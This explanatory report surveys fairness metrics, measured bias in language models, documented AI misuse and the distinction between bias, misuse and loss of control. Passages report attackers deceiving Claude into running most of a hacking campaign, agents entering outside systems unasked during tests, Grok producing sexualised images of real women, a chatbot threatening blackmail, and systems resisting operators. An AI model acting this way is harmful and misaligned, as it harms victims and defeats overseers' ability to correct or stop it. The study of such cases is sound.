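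In the two groups of 100, suppose the precision is 75% in group A and 65% in group B, and the miss rates are 35% and 25%. The formula then gives false positive rates of about 22% and 17%. The largest gap on any of the three measures is now 10 points, compared with the original tool's 17-point gap in false positive rates. Ten points is still a large gap for decisions about jail, and whether anyone can build a model with these rates depends on the data.

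This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. In that version, as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, either the base rates must become equal or the prediction must become perfect. This doesn't rule out a compromise at the tolerances people use in practice.

### Doubtful base rates

All these calculations depend on the recorded base rates being correct, but the records show arrests, which are a proxy for crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, even a careful fairness test may give the wrong answer.

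Suppose that 60 of 100 people in group A and 60 of 100 in group B reoffend, but the police arrest 50 from group A and only 30 from group B. The records will show base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the example, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Some of group B's apparent false positives will be people who reoffended but weren't arrested. A score calibrated to these records will also understate the risk in group B.

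Developers can't solve this just by adjusting the data until the base rates match. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Sariola and colleagues did so with hiring data. The result looked equal on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they checked it against data from an audit study.

### Changing the decision instead

Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of the whole system that makes the decision, so it is a mistake to look for it in the score. He questions whether COMPAS would be just even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, since courts would still be locking people up for crimes they have not committed yet, and defendants might still struggle to understand or challenge their scores. In his view, designers can use a fairness measure to detect problems but should never treat it as a constraint to satisfy.

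How officials use a score can matter more than its statistical properties. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. The researchers attributed this difference to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

The cutoff for detention matters too. In a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, people chose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Their answers implied that even a short jail stay is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If that is right, equalising the error rates would only spread unjustified detention more evenly.

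Even a perfect prediction does not show whom an intervention will help. Narayanan imagines two students who are equally likely to drop out of college, one because of poor grades and the other to found a company. Academic support would help the first student much more. He also cites work showing that, under certain conditions, an agency can do more good by spending money on extra places in a program than on better predictions of who needs them most.

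Even with these alternatives, someone still has to choose a measure of fairness. ProPublica and Northpointe could defend their different verdicts with the same counts because ProPublica measured how often harmless people were flagged, while Northpointe measured how often flags were correct. Developers have algorithms that can equalize either rate across groups, but a design can be called "unbiased" only after someone has specified which measure it must meet.

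## How biased are today's language models?

COMPAS gives each defendant a score, so researchers can compare scores across groups. A general-purpose language model answers whatever people ask it, so there is no single output to check. Bias may show up in the wording of a reference letter, the order of a shortlist, the salary a chatbot tells someone to ask for, or the accuracy of its answers. A model can treat groups equally in one task and unequally in another. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of three tasks in which answers to benchmark questions showed negligible bias but advice on negotiating a salary showed pronounced bias.

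Some users may get worse answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. All three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education, weak English or origins outside the United States. They were also more likely to answer condescendingly.

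People rarely tell a chatbot who they are, but their dialect may reveal it. Haq and Saldías gave two small open-weight models requests in African American, Singaporean and standard American English. Compared with the answers to standard American English, the answers to the other two dialects were slightly closer to a reference text from Wikipedia, but also more negative, especially on politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect requests with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results.

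### Changing one detail

Researchers most commonly test a model for bias by giving it two prompts that are identical except for one detail, such as a name. They have long tested employers the same way, by sending them matching job applications. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

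If a model consistently responds differently to two prompts that differ only in one detail, such as a name, that detail must be the cause. It is less clear what the detail conveys, because a name also hints at someone's education, income and citizenship. Rewording the rest of the prompt can also change the result, and a test that varies only names can't detect bias that other cues trigger.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used dialect as the cue. Many of their texts were tweets in African American English, paired with translations into standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue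 with "lazy", "intelligent" or another adjective. For each adjective, they could then calculate an association score:

average of log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English)]

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more strongly with the dialect. No prompt mentioned race.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the most advanced of which was GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they gave it only text in African American English, its top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the result.

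The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports how models decided imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When sentencing murderers, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court would decide a case on one tweet, so we can infer little about real trials from the size of these gaps. But the gaps went in the same direction for almost every model.

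Training with human feedback seemed to reduce overt prejudice against African Americans but not covert prejudice against speakers of African American English. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had this training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger models also showed less overt prejudice than small ones but more covert prejudice. The researchers attribute this pattern to developers filtering out the racism they know about, while nobody was checking for prejudice against a dialect.

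Somewhat newer models have the same problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the dialect versions less favorably, but most gaps were small or moderate. When the models saw both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring, where a model may compare several candidates at once.

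The largest gaps were in how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated the tweets seemed, and there was almost no gap for determination. So part of the effect may be a judgement of how formal the writing is rather than of the writer's character, though that would still harm a job applicant who writes in dialect.

### Word associations

A model can also pass the usual bias tests and still make stereotyped choices. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions designed to elicit guesses based on stereotypes. When a question gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

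The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people connect a group with an idea. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two names or labels after each. The score is

(share of the first category matched as the stereotype predicts) + (same share for the second category) − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. In one response, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

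Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased word associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also asked the models to make decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which of them should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. On average, the models' decisions also disadvantaged marginalised groups, but less strongly than their word associations did. A few results went the other way, including a preference for gay candidates.

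The association test has weaknesses. It forces the model to choose, and words like "dark" and "light" have good and bad meanings unrelated to people. Psychologists also disagree about whether the human version measures personal prejudice or just the patterns people encounter. A high score shows that a model has learned a stereotype, but researchers need a separate test to tell whether it affects the model's decisions.

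*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same contrast between open and hidden stereotyping in later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. But letting a model reason before it answers can greatly reduce hidden stereotyping. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) reran the 15 of Bai and colleagues' association tests that had shown consistent bias.

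| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

*Average association scores. The first row compares two different OpenAI models.*

Reasoning did not reduce associations for words unrelated to social groups, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. It may instead help some models detect and avoid stereotypes.

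Models can also develop new biases while they work. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign jobs to members of invented groups that did not differ in ability. The models still came to give different groups different jobs, a bias that a test for familiar stereotypes would miss.

### Hiring tests with opposite results

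Hiring is the most heavily tested use of language models, and the results conflict. In a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, three models ranked candidates by how closely their résumés matched a job description. The study used 39,814 sets of 80 equally qualified candidates, according to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%. But the chatbot-style models that Wang and colleagues tested favoured both women and Black candidates.

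The age of the model may explain some of the conflict. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job advertisements. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would invite each applicant to a phone interview.

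Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. This matches the gap in the field experiment with human employers. No later model significantly favoured white names.

| Model | Released | Gap in acceptance rates |
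|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.1 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.6 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.0 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant gap |

*Five of the 14 models tested by Gao and colleagues.*

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 other models favoured women, with Claude 3 Haiku showing the largest gap at 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini again showed no significant gap.

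Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training first pushed models past equality and later brought them closer to it. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, and their results support the first part of this explanation. But the evidence for the earlier bias towards white names is thin, because the audit included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo.

A yes-or-no answer also hides other kinds of bias. Keita and colleagues turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into male and female versions for each of six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. On average, all five estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. The recommendations described women as warmer and men as more assertive and capable, but the suggested jobs included management roles at only slightly different rates.

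Part of the salary gap came from stereotyped descriptions that the researchers had also added to the résumés, such as "people manager" for a woman and "technical lead" for a man. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

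Short, artificial prompts may also make models look fairer than they are. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once hiring prompts included realistic context. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

The newest model in Gao and colleagues' audit dates from April 2026. Neither the audit nor the dialect and association experiments include the leading models of late 2026. Results have changed so much between generations that the older figures are a poor guide to how the newer models behave.

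### From recommendation to rejection

People sometimes follow biased AI recommendations, which makes the bias more harmful. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The participants weren't filling real vacancies, so professional recruiters might be more careful.

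Real applicants seldom learn whether software played a part in their rejection, which makes discrimination hard to prove. The best-known legal case is Mobley v. Workday, filed in California in 2023. Derek Mobley claimed that the software company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleged that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

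The court has not ruled on whether the software discriminates. The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim, which the court provisionally allowed as a group action in May 2025. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments and gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

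Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored or ranked most of the people who joined the case. It also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison does not include how often each group of employers rejected people, so it cannot show that the features had no effect. The applicants' expert could not analyse age because the data Workday handed over did not include it.

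Of the three disputed features, one compares résumés with job advertisements, another rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. None is a chatbot, but the case matters for language models because it may settle whether a company that sells screening software is liable for discrimination by the employers who use it.

### What is a neutral answer?

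Political bias is harder to measure than hiring bias because people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be, whereas most agree that two identical applicants deserve the same treatment.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. It doesn't restrict what companies offer the public.

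OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias later that year. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from various political positions. Another model graded each answer for faults such as presenting a political opinion as its own, covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias. That percentage is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

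Anthropic instead tested whether models help opposing political sides equally well. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Both companies chose their own criteria and used language models as graders, which may have biases of their own.

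Symmetry works well for questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal, but badly when one side has the facts wrong. A model that produced equally strong arguments for and against a link between vaccines and autism would be even-handed but misleading. The US order's two principles can therefore conflict whenever the parties disagree about facts. The political centre also differs between countries, so an answer that seems moderate in Texas may seem right-wing in Sweden.

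Another approach is to ask the public. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see a left-wing slant, and instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But the survey measures perceptions, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who disputes the facts.

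## How are people misusing AI, and how much does it help them?

Many of the people who use AI to cheat, humiliate, spy on or injure others would have tried to do so without it. To judge how dangerous a type of misuse is, we need to know whether people are doing it and how much AI adds to what they could already do. Many people use AI for fraud, but it is unclear how much it helps them. Researchers are trying to measure how much AI could help with biological weapons before anyone uses AI in such an attack.

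### What AI adds

Researchers call this added ability uplift. In AI evaluation the word most often means a change in human performance that results from access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). If people either succeed or fail at a task, the uplift is

P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

How much a model appears to help a criminal depends on what it is compared with. Researchers usually compare it with an ordinary internet search, but a criminal who can't use one model may use another.

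How much AI helps also depends on what counts as success. Suppose a scammer writes to 1,000 people a week and 1% reply. With AI he writes to 10,000, but the messages are worse and only 0.5% reply. An experiment that compared single messages would find that AI made him less effective, yet he now gets 50 replies a week instead of 10.

The best evidence on uplift comes from randomised controlled trials, which randomly decide who gets to use the AI. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference between them must be due to the AI. But trials are slow and expensive. Four new leading models came out while one trial of laboratory work was running in 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI. That trial cost $1.9 million. Volunteers may also try less hard than a determined criminal, and researchers can only test them on a safe substitute for the crime.

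A quicker method is to compare a model with experts. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This shows what a model can answer when asked the right question, but not whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or be able to carry out the instructions.

Incident reports from victims, police and AI companies show how criminals use AI in practice, but not what they would have achieved without it. The reports also miss many cases, because victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI, and each company sees only what happens on its own service, which excludes open-weight models that people run at home.

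In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual imagery "well-documented" but find little systematic data on how common or severe this misuse is. Five months later, Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that misuse incidents "have grown precipitously", especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material.

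Both statements can be true, as known cases can increase while the total remains unknown. But the second is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the executive summary gives no count of incidents and more reports could partly reflect more users and more attention. The two documents also aren't independent, since Bengio, Casper and Mindermann worked on both.

### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints about internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. It was the first edition to count AI-related scams separately, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The 22,364 AI-related complaints accounted for $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses in the report.

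| Type of crime | All losses | AI-related losses | AI share | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Fake technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929m | $19m | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
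| All internet crime | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% | $20,700 | $39,900 |

*Losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Shares and averages calculated from its figures. In business email compromise, criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.*

The true share is probably higher than 4.3%. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise that AI may have been involved, because a scammer can use a chatbot to hold thousands of different conversations at once without any of them looking artificial. But the AI-related figure also overstates AI's contribution, because it includes everything the victim lost, even if AI only polished the messages and the fraud would have worked anyway.

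Voice cloning accounts for little of the recorded losses, despite the attention it gets. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, as happened to Deborah Del Mastro. Investment fraud made up 71% of all AI-related losses. Investment scammers use AI to write to their targets and to fake videos of celebrities or executives recommending an investment.

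INTERPOL (2026) puts the uplift much higher, saying that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. It doesn't explain in the announcement how this figure was calculated. In the FBI's data, AI-related complaints had higher average losses for investment fraud and business email compromise, but lower ones for romance fraud and fake technical support. INTERPOL's figure could still be right, because profit also depends on how many people a scammer can reach and what that costs. AI may help mainly by reducing labour, which has been a large expense. Scam centres involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked and forced to do the work.

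### Sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group used an AI tool to identify sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period, then scaled up the result.

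With a sample this large, chance could shift the 3 million figure by only about 1%. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. Allowing for chance alone, the true number could be between roughly 18,000 and 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" makes a bigger difference. The New York Times article *Musk's Chatbot Flooded X With Millions of Sexualized Images in Days* (2026) counted 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The campaign group's share was 65%, partly because it also included images of men and children. The group didn't examine what users had asked for, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist, and neither its figure nor the newspaper's is a count of victims.

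People could already fake such pictures with photo-editing software or specialised apps, but this took some skill or a deliberate search for the right app. Grok required one sentence on a site that people were already using. It also published the picture where the woman and her acquaintances might see it. Nobody has run a trial to measure what Grok added, but it probably made abuse so easy that people who would never have bothered before took part.

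X had some control over this. It restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and said the following week that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The European Commission announced in December that an EU ban on nudification apps had taken effect.

### Cyberattacks

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a campaign that the company had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the report, the attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

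These figures measure how much of the work Claude did, not how much more the attackers could do with its help. A state intelligence service already employs skilled hackers, and this group relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone could get. Claude mainly made the work faster and saved labour, sometimes making several requests a second. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same people would have broken into without Claude. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

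Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November, found that the hackers had prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

The tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the novelty was "not that the attacker had AI" but that the victim did, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the whole $6.3 billion would be a misleading measure of what AI adds for attackers. That sum is also seven times the AI-related losses in the FBI's report for 2025, so how statisticians classify this one theft could completely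 change the apparent trend.

Ordinary crime statistics are an especially poor measure of AI use in hacking, because victims usually have no way of knowing what wrote the code. The FBI recorded 16 AI-related complaints about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, with losses of $0. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups are using general-purpose AI in their operations.

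AI models have become much better at finding the flaws that hackers exploit. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann reported that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so these figures don't directly measure how much attackers gain. The danger is greatest for organisations that are slow to install fixes.

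Not every break-in by an AI system is misuse, since some agents have entered outside systems during tests without anyone asking them to.

### Influence campaigns

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Record summarised the company's findings in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

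Both campaigns combined AI with old methods. The operators seem to have had the most success where they borrowed credibility from a research centre or a news outlet, which ChatGPT alone couldn't supply. But an official denial shows only that a claim reached people, and may spread it further. We can't tell from OpenAI's account how many people changed their minds.

Experiments can measure how persuasive AI is, and it does very well in some of them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. From the evidence available a few months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had concluded only that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs.

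Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found a far weaker effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. But a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

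That second figure suggests the two studies conflict less than they seem to. AI can be very persuasive when someone chooses to discuss an issue with it, but it does little through occasional remarks in conversations about something else. Volunteers in a persuasion experiment have agreed to listen, whereas a propagandist first has to find an audience, and the Iranian comments apparently never reached one. The stealth experiment is also closer to a different danger, in which a company or government secretly slants a chatbot people already use.

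Neither experiment can rule out larger effects in practice. An election can be decided by less than a percentage point, and a campaign might focus on undecided voters. The evidence so far shows that AI is highly persuasive in conversation, but not that covert campaigns have gained much from it.

### Biological weapons

Research on whether AI helps people make biological weapons relies mostly on experiments, because waiting for incidents would be too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices make such weapons.

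Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work alone for eight weeks on tasks that model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

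Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The people with AI were therefore 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%.

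Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the stage. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

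Many specialists had expected AI to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. METR reports that the outcome surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk.

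That reassurance may not last. One explanation for the result was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that bad advice from the models also contributed.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked at a step where participants had to choose the right materials, which can be done on a computer and requires no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones, and used those. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 succeeded at the practical part, a rate of 41%, which is about twice what the original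 count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

AI already helps novices with biology work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people without biology training on eight sets of questions and tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites this result as a sign that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. However, the sample was small, and only ten people did the written and multiple-choice questions.

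*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested planning, which lies somewhere between answering questions and working in a laboratory. Non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and specialists graded them without knowing who had used a model. In every field, some of the AI's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's, but only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the researchers' threshold for "material uplift".

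A more recent trial, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, instead of the internet. Beam's developers wanted to know what its release would add to models that people could already use. Novices using Beam scored lower than those using Kimi K3 on a planning exercise about one pathogen, but the trial was small and the difference was not statistically significant. If each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every release can pass this kind of comparison while the total uplift over a world without AI keeps growing.

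Nearly all of these studies tested novices, who have the most to learn but are also the least likely to succeed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning exercises with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though even their best plans were not fully workable. Testing experts in a laboratory would be harder because, as METR points out, teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. METR urges researchers to start piloting such trials now.

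## How do bias and misuse differ from loss of control?

Misused systems, and most biased ones, do roughly what their operators ask, as the voice cloner and the hospital's cost-predicting algorithm did. In a loss of control, systems act against their operators' wishes, and the operators cannot reliably stop them.

In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly, as scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the chance, such as one with access to cloud computing. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities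 or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

Misalignment can cause loss of control, but the two are different. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Nobody had intended this behavior, but the company could still change the chatbot or switch it off.

Loss of control can also be passive. People might come to depend on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer steer events, even though no system resists them.

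### A test of three questions

| | Does a person intend the harm? | Does the system do what its operator asked? | Is it hard to stop because the system resists or evades? | Where remedies mainly act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | Usually not | Usually, though the request may be badly chosen | No | Data, training target and the decision itself |
| Deliberate misuse | Yes | Yes | No, though the person may evade | Access to dangerous abilities |
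| Loss of control | Usually not | No | Yes | What the system pursues, and limits on what it can do |

*"Operator" here means whoever is running or using the system.*

Intent matters because it affects whether the people involved will help fix the problem. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm helped the researchers look for a better target, whereas a criminal keeps looking for a way past the safeguards. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one request through. A 1% error rate can therefore be tolerable when failures are accidental but far too high when an attacker can keep trying.

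Making a system follow its operator's wishes more closely helps prevent loss of control, but it does nothing to stop an operator who wants to commit fraud. It may even make misuse worse, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. With bias, the operator often has to change the request, for example by asking the system to predict illness instead of costs.

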